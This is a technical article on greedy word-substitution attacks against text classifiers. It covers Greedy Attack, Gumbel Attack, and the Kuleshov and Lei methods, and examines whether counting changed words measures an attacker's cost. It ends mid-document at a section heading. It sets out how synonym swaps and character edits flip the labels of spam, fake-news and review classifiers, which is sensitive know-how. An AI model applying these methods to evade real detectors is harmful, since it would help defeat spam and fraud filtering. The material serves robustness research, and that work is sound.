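# Greedy word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and the limits of counting changes as the attacker's cost

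## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and the cost of a change

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Spam filters divide email into spam and legitimate mail, and other classifiers mark film reviews as positive or negative or sort news stories by subject. Someone who wants the wrong label can edit the text until the classifier gives it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have written many programs that do this editing automatically, often by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. Researchers usually limit how many words, or what percentage of the text, the attacker may change. Such counts are easy to compute and compare, but they measure the attacker's cost well only if every change costs about the same, which is far from true in some settings.

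Most classifiers compute a score for every label and report the label with the highest one. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, write F(x) for the scores that a neural network gives to an input x. With m possible labels, F(x) is a list of m numbers between 0 and 1, and the last step, the softmax, makes them add up to 1. The score for a label is the classifier's confidence in it, but a classifier can give a wrong label a score of 99%. With only two labels, one number is enough. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write f(x) for the score of one of the two classes, and the label depends on whether f(x) is above 1/2.

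*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, a survey by Huq and Pervin (2020), shows how an attack changes a classifier's confidence in its label for a film review. The review includes the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the classifier labels it negative with 78.0% confidence. An attack published by Alzantot and colleagues in 2018 replaces two uses of "terrible" with "horrific" and the third with "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labels the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although any reader would still see it as negative. Since the two scores add up to 100%, confidence in "negative" has fallen from 78.0% to 40.2%.

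The edited review is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier under attack, called the target classifier, gives the wrong label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define the term more broadly, to include any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a correctly labelled one. They trace the interest in small changes to Szegedy and colleagues, who altered the pixels of a picture so slightly that people typically saw no difference, but the classifier gave it a different label. Researchers who moved on to text adopted the idea of a small change and had to decide what "small" would mean for words.

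### What the attacker can see

The method of attack depends on what information the attacker can get from the target classifier. With full access, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls white-box, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's confidence would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send trial inputs, called queries, and look at the answers. Some services return confidence scores, while others return only a label.

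In the review example, an attacker who sees scores might delete one "terrible" and see the confidence in "negative" drop from 78% to 65%, then delete "slightly" and see no change. Those two queries show which word to work on. An attacker who sees only labels would get "negative" both times and learn almost nothing. Label-only attacks therefore tend to work backwards. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a common opening in which the attacker swaps words for random synonyms until the label flips, however badly the text reads, and then restores original words wherever the label stays flipped.

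Guo and colleagues report that most real-world services give no confidence scores, which would rule out attacks that rely on changes in confidence. Much recent work accepts that restriction. *PivotAttack* (2026) defines the task as finding a text that keeps the original meaning but misleads the classifier, within a fixed limit on queries. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, run several label-only attacks one after another against small classifiers and the large language model Qwen2.5.

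### Why words need a search

A pixel is a number, so an attacker with gradients can make every pixel in an image very slightly brighter or darker at once, choosing for each the direction that increases the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method, which Xu and colleagues describe, does this in a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient), where ε is a small number and the gradient is that of the classifier's error. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, because there is no word one per cent of the way from "terrible" to "horrific". Neural networks do turn each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker can change those slightly, but the new list will almost never match an actual word. The attacker therefore has to choose which words to replace, and with what.

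A word's candidate set is the set of replacements that an attack may use for it. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count the possible altered texts in *Searching for a Search Method*. If a text has W words with T candidates each, every position has T + 1 options, counting the original word, so there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with 10 candidates each, that is 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 21 billion years.

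If at most two words can change, there are 20 × 10 = 200 ways to change one word. There are 190 pairs of words, each with 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of replacements, so there are 19,000 ways to change exactly two. The total is 19,200, which would take about 19 seconds at the same speed.

| Most words the attacker may change | Altered versions of a 20-word text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 19,200 |
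| 3 | 1,159,200 |
| 4 | 49,609,200 |
| 20 (no limit) | about 6.7 × 10²⁰ |

So a limit on changes keeps the altered text close to the original and makes the search small enough to run. The second benefit would be a reason to count changes even if the count didn't measure anyone's cost.

Ten candidates per word is a high estimate if the rules for synonyms are strict. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) reports that, in a synonym space of 65,713 entries, the average entry has 0.72 neighbours under a demanding similarity threshold. At that rate, a 20-word text has about 14 possible replacements in all. If they fall on 14 different words, only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 versions exist, including the original, and an attacker can try them all. The rules for candidates also explain much of the difference in reported success rates between attacks. Yoo and colleagues ran one greedy search against one classifier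 of Yelp reviews under different rules for acceptable replacements. The search succeeded on 39.5% of the texts under one set of rules and on 93.2% under another.

Greedy search is the usual method when there are too many versions to try. The program tries every allowed single change, keeps the one with the best score, and repeats the process on the result until the label flips or it reaches the limit. It never undoes a change. The score normally measures how far confidence in the correct label falls. Yoo and colleagues score an altered text x′ as 1 − F_y(x′), where y is the correct label. For two changes to the 20-word text, greedy search needs at most 200 + 190 = 390 queries instead of 19,200.

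Greedy search can miss the smallest set of changes that flips the label. Suppose the target classifier chooses between two labels and gives the correct one 90% confidence. Replacement A alone lowers that to 70%, while B alone or C alone lowers it to 85%. B and C together lower it to 40%, which flips the label, but A with either of them gets no lower than 62%. Greedy search picks A first and then needs at least three changes, although B and C would have been enough. Guo and colleagues object to greedy search because it can't undo a choice, and each choice rules out combinations it might have needed.

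This seems not to have mattered much on the Yelp reviews. Yoo and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step. Keeping eight raised the success rates only from 39.5% to 42.7% and from 93.2% to 95.6%, and took between five and seven times as many queries.

### A count is a price list with one price

Write the original text as the words w₁ to wₙ and the altered one as w′₁ to w′ₙ. The modification count is the number of positions at which they differ, and the modification rate is that number divided by n. Chen and colleagues write the rate as

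(1/n) Σᵢ 1(wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The film review above has 40 words, counting "FBI/CIA" as one, and the attack changed five of them, so its modification rate is 12.5%. A fixed rate means very different things for different texts. In two of the collections that Chen and colleagues use, the average lengths are 8 and 151 words. A 10% limit would allow 15 changes in a text of 151 words and none in a text of eight, where a single word is already 12.5%.

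Both measures are special cases of a cost function c(x, x′), a rule that assigns an expense to turning x into x′. Kireev and colleagues ask very little of such a function: it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when nothing changes. It need not be symmetric, so raising a value may cost more than lowering it. For their attacks they add the assumption that the cost is additive (they say "modular"):

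c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Here i runs over the features of the input, which are word positions in a text or columns in a table of payments. Each feature has its own cost for each possible change, and the total is the sum of the costs of the changes made. If cᵢ is 1 when xᵢ and x′ᵢ differ and 0 when they match, the total is the modification count. If cᵢ is instead 1/n when they differ, the total is the modification rate.

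Counting changes is therefore already a choice of costs, in which every changed position costs one unit, whatever the replacement. Swapping "film" for "films" costs the same as swapping it for "opera". Kireev and colleagues use a toy payment with two features, an amount of $200 and an Android phone. Raising the amount to $201, raising it to $2,000 and switching to an iPhone each count as one change, so each costs 1. Costs measured in money, like those they use for card fraud, can distinguish these changes.

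Counting changes also relies on additivity, which is a substantive assumption. It excludes cases where the cost per change falls as the number of changes grows, or where one change lowers the cost of the next. No function of x and x′ alone, additive or not, accounts for the work of searching. Two attackers may arrive at the same x′, one after 50 queries and the other after 5,000, and c(x, x′) is the same for both. Chen and colleagues therefore limit queries separately, in addition to limiting the modification rate and the loss of similarity.

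### What the limit is a limit on

A rule that an attack may change at most 10% of the words might be meant to keep readers from noticing, to preserve the meaning, or to represent the limits of the attacker's resources. These goals require different measures. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between the first two with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes only one word in eight and leaves a natural sentence, but it alters the meaning. Replacing it with "5umm3r's" preserves the meaning, but the tampering is obvious. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and the grammar but would still make a reader suspicious.

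With images, these two concerns usually coincide, because a change too small to see leaves the content of the picture the same. Text doesn't allow invisible changes, since, as Morris and colleagues point out, two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. They give an example that is about as close as text gets, in which changing "film" to "films" in a ten-word film review flips the label.

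Whether an attacker needs to go unnoticed depends on who is looking. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright detector. The viewers want to see the match, so they will put up with a cropped picture or footage of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. The streamer has to preserve the content but hardly needs to hide the changes. Other attackers need only an input that looks genuine, which doesn't have to resemble a particular original, and some can send anything they like. According to *SoK* (2024), research has historically concentrated on changes that people cannot detect and changes that preserve content, and has only more recently studied these less constrained attackers.

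Text attacks mostly follow that pattern. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that earlier work limited visible change, for example by capping the number of words changed, while later work tried to measure the change in meaning. Both stand in for human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. Guo and colleagues want low modification rates so that adversarial texts escape human notice, and Yoo and colleagues list the percentage of changed words among their measures of quality, but neither group treats it as a cost to the attacker.

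Models of fraud start from the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues see no sensible way to judge whether a switch from Android to iPhone is imperceptible, and they don't require the altered record to keep its original meaning. They count an attack as successful if the change is feasible, within budget and gets past the detector. They measure what the change costs, and object that counting changes can't handle features as different as a phone and an amount. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint about their own field, text research, in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, arguing that security work should begin with the goals of real attackers.

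For an attacker who already has a word-substitution program, replacing words, such as "terrible" with "horrific", costs practically nothing, whether the program changes one word or twenty. However, Guo and colleagues note that queries to the classifier cost money and that a long run of nearly identical inputs can expose the attacker.

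## Greedy Attack on reviews, questions and news

Greedy Attack is a word-substitution program that first appeared in 2018. Its only limit is k, the number of words it may change. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents it as an attack for anyone who can query a classifier and see its confidence scores. The program finds the k words most important to the classifier's prediction, then looks for the most damaging replacement for each. If the classifier processes text character by character, the program replaces characters in the same way.

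### Choosing positions, then words

The text x has d positions, each holding a word from a dictionary W. One entry, w₀, is a blank that should contribute nothing to the label, such as the padding that brings short texts up to a standard length. Masking a word means replacing it with w₀. Yang and colleagues let Ỹ equal 1 if the classifier labels the altered text differently from the original, and 0 otherwise. They then pose two problems.

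First stage: x̂ = arg max P(Ỹ = 1 | a, x), over the texts a that come from x by masking at most k words

Second stage: x̃ = arg max P(Ỹ = 1 | a, x), over the texts a that come from x̂ by filling each blank with a word from W′

Here "arg max" means the text that gives the highest value, and W′ is the candidate set. If Ỹ is taken literally, it is either 0 or 1 for each text, so most trial changes would score 0 and give the search no guidance. A working program needs a graded score, such as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in its original label.

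A long text has too many combinations to try them all, so Greedy Attack first scores each word separately. It masks one word at a time and queries the classifier after each masking. It then selects the k words with the highest scores and goes through their positions in order, trying every candidate replacement at each position and keeping the best one before moving to the next.

The first stage takes d queries and the second takes k|W′|, where |W′| is the number of candidates per position. Yang and colleagues write the total as O(d + k|W′|), which ignores constant factors and small extras such as the query for the original label. For a 20-word text with ten candidates per word and k = 2, the total is 20 + 20 = 40 queries, compared with the 390 a full greedy search may need.

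The search that takes less computation is also cruder. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, object that it ranks the positions once and doesn't account for how one change alters the importance of the others. It also can't insert anything, which matters for character-level attacks.

Yang and colleagues justify scoring words singly with a lower bound. Suppose the program picked its positions by k random draws from the same distribution and masked every position that came up. Draws may coincide, so it might mask fewer than k. Let pᵢ be the probability that a draw lands on position i, and let sᵢ be the score after masking position i alone. If every draw lands on position i, the score is sᵢ. A weighted average of the sᵢ can't exceed the largest of them, so the best distribution achieves at least

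max over p of Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ

and the d queries of the first stage supply every sᵢ in that sum. The argument for the second stage is similar, with candidates in place of positions. It works as long as the attacker is free to leave the other chosen words as they were.

Yang and colleagues state that the sum is largest when each pᵢ is proportional to sᵢ, but a weighted average is largest when all the weight falls on the highest score. With scores of 0.4 and 0.2, proportional weights give 0.33, while full weight on the first gives 0.4. The program ranks positions by sᵢ in any case, but the corrected bound shows only that masking up to k words can do at least as well as masking the best single word. It implies nothing about the words ranked second to kth. If a review calls a film both wonderful and marvellous, masking either word leaves the other to indicate a positive review, so both may rank low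 even though masking the pair would flip the label. A guarantee that greedy search comes close to the best possible result needs further assumptions about the classifier.

### The attack by hand

In an invented example, a classifier labels the nine-word review "Slow start but a superb and moving final hour" positive with 88% confidence. The attacker sets k = 2 and, in the first stage, masks each word in turn.

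| Masked word | Confidence in "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 93% | 0.07 |
| start | 88% | 0.12 |
| but | 80% | 0.20 |
| a | 88% | 0.12 |
| superb | 61% | 0.39 |
| and | 87% | 0.13 |
| moving | 70% | 0.30 |
| final | 86% | 0.14 |
| hour | 88% | 0.12 |

"Superb" and "moving" have the two highest scores, so the program ignores the other seven words. Suppose each has three candidate replacements. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" raises confidence in "positive" to 90%. With "splendid" it is 81%, and with "terrific" 66%. The program keeps "terrific" and tries replacing "moving". Confidence is now 60% with "touching", 57% with "stirring" and 44% with "emotional". The result is "Slow start but a terrific and emotional final hour", which the classifier labels negative with 56% confidence. The attack took 16 queries, one for the original label, nine for the masks and six for the candidates.

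The number k sets how many positions from the top of the ranking the second stage works through. With k = 1 the attack would have failed, stopping at "terrific" and 66%. With k = 3 it would have gone on to "but" even though the label had already flipped, because the published algorithm doesn't check for success after each substitution.

Nothing else in the procedure counts against the attacker. "Terrific" counts the same as "splendid", and the program picks whichever word lowers confidence most, even when a milder one would have been enough. The 16 queries don't count either. An attacker trying to limit queries might skip words like "a" and "and", but Greedy Attack masks them like any others.

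For words, Yang and colleagues do restrict the candidates. They use GloVe, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it, and allow only replacements within a distance of 0.5 from the original. As a cost function, this filter would assign a cost of 1 to every replacement inside the limit and an infinite cost to every replacement outside it. A word at distance 0.49 would cost the same as one at 0.05, and raising the limit to 0.6 would admit more words at that same cost. If the cost increased with distance, a distant replacement would use up more of the attacker's budget, and the attacker would have to decide whether it was worth two close ones.

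GloVe distance is also an unreliable guide to meaning, because opposites often appear in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", and "west", "north" and "south" among those of "east". Its remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the vectors so that known synonyms move together and known opposites move apart. The nearest neighbours of "expensive" then become words like "costly" and "pricey". Yang and colleagues mention counter-fitting as a possible improvement but filter on plain GloVe distance.

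Some of their published examples seem inconsistent with any filter on meaning. In a question about songs by the Dave Matthews Band, the attack replaces "band" with "cup", and the label changes from entertainment and music to sports. In another example, "patent attorney" becomes "christians attorney". An earlier version by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) had no such filter. It drew replacement words from the 500 most frequent in the data, and in one review it replaced "subtle" with "worst", producing "a rather less than worst allusion".

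### Results on three classifiers

Yang and colleagues attacked three neural networks, each trained on a different collection of texts. Two were convolutional networks, which detect short patterns of neighbouring words or characters. The third was an LSTM, which processes a text in order and carries information forward.

| Collection | Labels | Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
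| IMDB film reviews | 2 | Convolutional, reads words | 351,002 | 90.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers questions | 10 | LSTM, reads words | 7,146,166 | 70.84% |
| AG's News items | 4 | Convolutional, reads characters | 11,337,988 | 90.09% |

The experiments allowed one to five changed words in the reviews and questions, and one to ten changed characters in the news. They measured how often the classifier gave the altered text the same label it had given the original, whether or not that label was correct. The LSTM mislabeled nearly three in ten Yahoo! Answers texts before any attack, and an attack that changed one of those labels to the correct one would count as a success.

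On all three collections, Greedy Attack lowered agreement further than any of the other methods Yang and colleagues tried. Their abstract reports that after five changed characters the news classifier did no better than random selection, which with four labels means agreement on about one text in four. They give the average news item as 278.6 words, but that is probably a count of characters, since Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, give 43 words for the same collection. If so, five characters are less than 2% of the text. The classifier moved one item about the broadcaster Howard Stern from business to world news after "Sirius" became "Skrius", "Shock" became "Shopk" and "satellite" became "satihlhte".

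The chance rate of one in four is only a reference point here. An attacker who keeps substituting words can push agreement well below it, because a classifier under attack isn't guessing at random.

Greedy Attack needs new queries for every text. With 500 candidates and k = 2, an average IMDB review takes more than 1,300. Gumbel Attack, the second program that Yang and colleagues describe, moves that work to a training phase. It trains one neural network to pick the positions and another to pick the words, using texts like those it will attack. Training by gradients requires choices that can vary smoothly, but picking one word from a list is a discrete choice. During training, the "Gumbel trick" therefore replaces that choice with a weighted mixture of all the options plus random noise. After training, the program alters new texts without querying the target classifier.

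Gumbel Attack was the fastest method on every collection, even with its training time spread over the test texts, but it succeeded less often than Greedy Attack. The attacker also has to fix k before training. On the Yahoo! questions, Gumbel Attack seems to have learned a stock word for each topic. It inserts "cup" to get a text labelled as sports and "bush" to get one labelled as politics. For example, it changes "photoshop tutorials" to "bush bush" in one request.

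An attacker might also save queries by preparing texts against one classifier and using them on another. Yang and colleagues tested this and found that Greedy Attack's altered questions worked about as well on new Yahoo! classifiers as on the original, but its altered film reviews were somewhat less effective on new classifiers. Gumbel Attack's texts remained effective for both questions and reviews.

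These figures are old, and both classifiers and attacks have since changed. Singh and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model from 2018, with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters a pool of trial texts. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 84.2% to 19.5%, with 20.7% of the words changed. On AG's News it fell only from 95.1% to 73.2%, with 12.3% changed. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked two chat models, with seven and eight billion parameters, that return no scores. They asked each model how confident it was and used its answers to guide the word swaps. Changing at most five words, they succeeded on 38.3% of the news items with one model and 30.7% with the other.

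Changes to single characters have stayed more dangerous. An attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues inserts, deletes and replaces characters, and re-ranks the positions after every edit. It succeeded 98.5% of the time against BERT on AG's News, with an average of 3.7 edits. Some defences now come with proofs. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a news classifier that is proven to label 38.8% of items correctly after any single-character edit, and 13.9% after any two.

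### What readers made of the changes

A small number of changed words is supposed to mean that the text still reads much as it did, and Yang and colleagues tested this on people. They ran four attacks on a random sample of IMDB reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, changing more words until the label flipped. Five paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged each original and altered review as positive, negative or neutral. Yang and colleagues counted the readers as misled if the majority chose "neutral" or the wrong label, or if there was no majority.

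The experiments also included three older methods. Delete-1 Score masks each word in turn to see how far confidence falls, much as Greedy Attack does in its first stage, but then leaves the k words with the largest drops masked. Saliency FGSM uses gradients to choose both the words to replace and their replacements. DeepWordBug scores each word by its effect together with the words before it and, separately, with the words after it.

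| Texts | Reader accuracy | Mean words changed | Points of accuracy lost per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 89.0% | 0 | – |
| Greedy Attack | 84.4% | 2.12 | 2.2 |
| Saliency FGSM | 80.7% | 9.20 | 0.9 |
| Delete-1 Score | 77.1% | 18.16 | 0.7 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.6% | 25.82 | 0.3 |

Greedy Attack changed the fewest words and misled readers least, and Yang and colleagues attribute the second result to the first. The other three attacks don't fit that explanation. DeepWordBug changed the most words, nearly 26 per review, and should have misled readers most if the count measured harm to them. But readers did better on its reviews than on those altered by Saliency FGSM, which changed about nine words, or Delete-1 Score, which changed about 18.

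The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that Greedy Attack reduced readers' accuracy more than seven times as much per changed word as DeepWordBug did. This is roughly what one would expect from an attack that targets the words that convey the verdict. DeepWordBug, as originally proposed, alters characters within the words it selects, which may leave many of them readable, while masking removes a word entirely.

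These gaps are too small to establish how the methods rank. If each method had been tested on 200 reviews, as Yang and colleagues did for Gumbel Attack, the 4.5-point difference between DeepWordBug and Delete-1 Score would be only slightly more than one standard error, and a repeat could easily reverse it. The table can't prove that more changes do less harm, but it doesn't support the idea that harm rises steadily with the number of changes.

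The comparison of Greedy Attack with Delete-1 Score is more reliable. The two rank words in nearly the same way, so most of the difference between 2.12 and 18.16 words must come from the second stage, in which Greedy Attack looks for a damaging replacement and Delete-1 Score leaves a blank. Greedy Attack changes fewer words because each replacement strongly affects the classifier, and such replacements may also affect the reader.

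A separate test of Gumbel Attack used 200 successfully attacked texts from each of two collections. On IMDB, where it changed two words, reader accuracy fell from 83.3% to 75.8%. This 7.5-point drop compares with 4.6 points for Greedy Attack, which changed about as many words but in different reviews. Gumbel Attack chose its replacements from the 500 most frequent words, with no filter on distance. On AG's News, it changed ten characters, and accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.2%, a smaller drop than two changed words caused on IMDB.

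Even so, the test is easy to pass. Readers only have to judge the overall verdict of a review that averages more than 300 words, so they can find one sentence absurd or false and still answer correctly. In later studies, readers answered more probing questions. Yang and colleagues print many of the changes in full, and these show problems that the overall verdict can hide.

The attack changed the label of several reviews by replacing just one word. In a two-out-of-ten review of a "very badly made film", it changes "ridiculous" to "outrageous", and the classifier switches to positive, though no reader would. In another review, "the struggles of life" becomes "the struggles of lives" and the label goes from positive to negative, again with hardly any change in meaning. "The main reason I loved this movie" becomes "the main reason I beloved this movie", which is bad English but easy to understand.

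In a fond review of a comedy with Michael Keaton, the reviewer thinks Keaton is the worst actor in it but says he is surrounded by a "fantastic" cast who know exactly how to play the spoof. The attack changes "fantastic" to "unconvincing", and the classifier's label flips to negative. The modification count is 1, the same as for "life" and "lives", and the modification rate is about 1%, since the review has about 100 words. The change reverses the reviewer's judgement of the cast, but the rest of the review still recommends renting the film with friends, so a reader might well still call it positive. The test would then record that this change had misled no one.

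## Paraphrasing words and sentences under percentage limits

Greedy Attack limits the attacker to a fixed number of word changes, the same for a one-line question as for a 300-word review. Other attacks of the period limit the percentage of words changed, which allows more changes in longer texts. In *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) let their program change up to half the words of an email, a restaurant review or a news story, with added limits on changes in meaning and fluency. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) lowered the word limit to 20%, but also let their program rewrite whole sentences under a separate limit. They also set out to prove that greedy search comes close to the best possible attack.

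### Limits on meaning and fluency

Kuleshov and colleagues pick a wrong label y′ and look for the altered text x′ that maximises J(x′), the classifier's confidence in y′. The altered text has to meet three conditions:

Modification rate: at most δ

Meaning: ‖v − v′‖ < γ₁

Fluency: |log P(x′) − log P(x)| < γ₂

Here v and v′ are the averages of the word vectors in the two texts, and P is the probability that a language model assigns to a text. The model predicts each word from the two before it. The experiments set δ to 0.5, γ₁ to 0.2 and γ₂ to 2. With γ₂ at 2, the altered text can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times more or less probable than the original. The fluency limit applies in both directions so that a clumsy original stays about as clumsy. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped this limit for spam because many of the messages were too malformed for the language model to be useful.

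The candidates for each word are its 15 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to separate synonyms from opposites. The program runs a full greedy search over these candidates. It stops when confidence in the wrong label reaches 0.7, when half the words have changed, or when no allowed replacement remains. For a 150-word text, each step can take 150 × 15 = 2,250 queries, and the search can run for 75 steps.

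Unlike a count, the meaning limit gives more weight to a distant replacement than to a close one. But replacing one word in n with a word at distance d moves the average by only d/n, so longer texts allow more changes here too. The measure also isn't additive, because two replacements that move the average in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving a text with two changed words counted as unchanged in meaning.

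In a control experiment, Kuleshov and colleagues replaced words with random members of their candidate sets. An LSTM that detected fake news with 93.0% accuracy scored 94.6% on the randomly altered stories and 37.0% on the greedily altered ones. The random version rarely reaches its target, so it presumably changes at least as many words as the greedy one. If the number of changes measures the attacker's effort, the random attack would take at least as much effort, even though it did not lower the LSTM's accuracy.

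Some of the greedy changes altered facts. "Monday, March 16" became "Thursday, March 16", and "republicans backing Trump" became "republicans backing Obama". In one restaurant review, the "second worst" Thai food the writer had eaten became the "second largest". Kuleshov and colleagues note that factual errors may not matter in fake reviews or fake news. Five people judged each text in a sample. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on Yelp reviews and from 64% to 58% on news, but rose from 87% to 93% on email.

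TextAttack, a software library of attacks on text classifiers, includes a version of the attack with the same limits on words and meaning but a newer language model. This version stops once the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls below 70%. With two labels, it can stop while the classifier still favors the correct label at 69%, whereas the original program would continue until the wrong label reached 70%. The original algorithm works on any sequence of discrete symbols, and Kuleshov's later work extends to DNA.

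### Sentences first, then five words at a time

The attack by Lei and colleagues also aims for 0.7 confidence in a wrong label. It has two stages:

1. The program collects paraphrases of each sentence that are close to it in meaning. It then rewrites sentences greedily, each time choosing the paraphrase that most raises confidence in the wrong label, until it reaches 0.7 or the sentence limit.
2. If confidence is still below 0.7, the program collects candidate words that fit the meaning and syntax. In each round it uses the classifier's gradient to choose up to five positions, searches greedily for replacements there and changes those words together. It repeats this until it reaches 0.7 or has changed 20% of the words.

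In one example, an LSTM classifier labels a review of a dog groomer positive with 100% confidence. The program changes one sentence, "The pricing is also cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there", to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below". The classifier then labels the review negative with 100% confidence. The new sentence is slightly garbled, since no names appear below it, but the reviewer still plainly likes the groomer.

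In another example, a convolutional network labels a story about police raids in Brussels as real news with 100% confidence. After changes to sentences and words, it labels the story fake with 71% confidence, just past the stopping point. In the altered version, the five men who "played a part" in the bombings become five people who "took a shot" in them.

The gradient saves queries because it gives a rough estimate of each replacement's effect without testing it. If a word's vector changes from V(w) to V(w′), the estimated change in the score is

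gradient · (V(w′) − V(w))

These estimates add up across words. If they were exact, the attacker could pick the best replacement at each position and keep the m largest effects. Lei and colleagues prove that this simplified problem is easy. But the estimate is reliable only for small movements, and even synonyms can be far apart. The program therefore uses gradients to choose positions and the classifier's actual outputs to choose words. With 15 candidates at each of five positions, trying the positions in turn takes 75 queries a round, compared with 2,250 for the older search on a 150-word text. The attacker needs white-box access to get the gradient, which the percentage limits don't count as a cost.

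### Finding the best m changes

Lei and colleagues number the options for each word, with 0 for the original and 1 to k − 1 for its replacements. A list l = (l₁, …, lₙ) then describes an altered text T_l(x), and the number of non-zero entries in l, written ‖l‖₀, is the modification count. If C is the classifier's score for the wrong label, the attacker's problem is

maximise C(T_l(x)) over all l with ‖l‖₀ ≤ m

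They also write the attacker's problem as a choice of a set of positions, S. Let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can get by changing some, all or none of the words at the positions in S. The attacker wants the S with at most m positions that makes f(S) largest.

This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Lei and colleagues show this with subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 14 and 21 and the target is 25. In a four-word text, each original word adds one of these numbers to a total, each replacement adds zero, and the classifier's score is highest when the total is exactly 25. The best attack replaces the second and third words, leaving 4 + 21. Anyone who could always find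 the best attack quickly could therefore also solve subset-sum quickly.

The difficulty of the search depends on m, the number of words the attacker may change, growing with the length of the text. If m is fixed at a small number such as two, an attacker can try every combination even in a fairly long text. Under a percentage limit, m grows with the text. A 20% limit allows 30 changes in a 150-word text, and with 15 candidates per word, there are more than 10⁶⁶ ways to change exactly 30 words.

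### Why diminishing returns help greedy search

Greedy search does much better if f is submodular, meaning that changes have diminishing returns. For any set of positions S contained in a larger set T, and any position i outside T,

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T)

If changing a word adds 10 points by itself, it can add at most 10 after other words have changed. The function f also never decreases as S grows, because the attacker can leave the extra words unchanged.

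Suppose the best m changes would raise the score by R. At any point in a greedy search, adding those m positions to the ones already chosen would close the whole remaining gap. With diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/m of it or more. Greedy search picks the largest gain available, so it closes at least 1/m of the gap at every step. After m steps, the gap is at most

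(1 − 1/m)ᵐ R ≤ R/e

and greedy search has achieved at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible rise. For small m the guarantee is better, at 75% for two changes and 67% for five. The argument relies on every change costing the same. When prices differ, as they do in card fraud, the search also has to weigh each gain against its price.

Reaching 63% of the best rise doesn't always flip the label. Suppose the score is a confidence that starts at 2% and the best changes would raise it to 98%. The general guarantee is then a rise of 61 points, to 63%, which flips a two-label classifier but falls short of the 0.7 stopping point. If the best changes would reach only 75%, the guarantee is about 48%, and the attack may fail even though successful changes exist.

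Lei and colleagues present two theorems stating that f is submodular for certain neural networks. The first concerns a convolutional network, whose filters respond to short windows of neighbouring words and pass on their strongest response anywhere in the text. It assumes that:

- the network has no softmax layer, so its score is a raw number and not a confidence
- the windows don't overlap
- the weights in the last layer aren't negative
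- every replacement makes every filter respond at least as strongly as the original word did (an assumption in the proof).

The second theorem concerns a recurrent network that carries a single number from one word to the next. Its activation function, which turns each incoming sum into the next value, must be non-decreasing and concave, so that equal increases in the input have less and less effect. The proof also requires the weights on the hidden value to be non-negative.

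The classifiers in the experiments don't meet these conditions. The convolutional network has overlapping three-word windows, and the LSTM has 512 hidden units, but the theorem allows only one. It also uses tanh, which is concave only for positive inputs.

Even for the simplified convolutional network, the first theorem is too broad. Suppose a filter's strongest response is 1, from a window elsewhere in the text. In a two-word window, replacing either word raises the response from 0 to 0.8, and replacing both raises it to 1.6. Since the network uses only the strongest response, the first replacement adds nothing and the second adds 0.6. This example meets all the theorem's assumptions but has increasing returns. Having several candidates per word can cause a similar problem, because the best choice for one word may change once others have changed. The proof works if each window holds one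 word and each word has one candidate.

### Two changes that work only together

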